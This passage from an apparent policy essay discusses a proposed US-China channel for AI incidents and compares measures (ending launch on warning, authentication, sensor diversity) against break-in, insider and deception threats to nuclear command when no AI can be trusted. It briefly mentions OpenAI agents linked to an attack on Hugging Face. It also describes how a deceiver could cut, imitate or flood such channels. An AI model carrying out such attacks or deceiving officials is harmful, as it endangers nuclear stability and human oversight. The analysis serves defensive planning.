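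Much of the difficult work in setting up a US-China channel for AI incidents comes before either side sends a message. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. OpenAI took a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a notice that depended on the developer identifying the cause would arrive far too late for a missile warning. It could still help with an intrusion discovered during a slower crisis. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, said that reports of incidents affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

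Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline could help but does not see how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Agreeing in advance what evidence to share, such as network records or the software the intruder left behind, would make the hotline much more useful.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled partly on a maritime safety agreement between the two countries' armed forces. Regular contact would let officials practise and get to know each other before a crisis. However, political anger can close such a channel at the kind of moment when it might be needed. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited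 Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

A deceiver would attack these channels too. It might cut the line just before a false warning, imitate a foreign official or send so many false incident reports that staff stopped reading them. Codes, several separate routes and daily tests would make these attacks harder. Crews could follow a rule that a message can be a reason to wait but a dead line is never evidence of an attack. A state planning a real attack could exploit this rule by sending a false reassurance, which is another reason waiting is safest for countries whose submarines can retaliate later.

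The table compares how much each measure would do against the three routes if no AI could be trusted.

| Measure | Break-in | Insider | Deception | Main cost or weakness | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending launch on warning | Strong: fake missiles never land | Strong: other people have time to check | Strong, unless a leader decides to strike first | A real attack may destroy silos and leaders | Nuclear commanders, senators from missile states |
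| Lowering alert levels | Strong, even against a forged order | Strong | Strong, even against a decision to strike first | Rivals may race to restore readiness | Missile forces |
| Survivable forces | Indirect: make waiting safer | Indirect | Indirect | Expensive, and can shorten a rival's warning time | Budget officials; navies resist patrol limits |
| Different sensors and links | Strong if they share no flaw | Moderate: requires more insiders | Weak against false political news | Duplicate equipment and staff | Planners who want one connected network |
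| Stronger authentication | Moderate: fails if the sender's computer is compromised | Weak if the insider holds the keys | Strong against forged calls, weak against false news | Lost codes and delays | Officers who fear blocking a real order |
| Fail-safe reviews | Moderate | Moderate | Weak without realistic drills | Go out of date, and findings could help attackers | Secretive military organisations |
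| Non-interference promises | Weak directly, but fewer state intrusions to misread or take over | None | Weak | Hard to verify, and do not bind an AI | Intelligence agencies, cyber forces |
| Direct communication | Moderate if the two sides share sensor data | Moderate | Moderate | A deceiver can cut or imitate the channel | Governments that fear revealing secrets |
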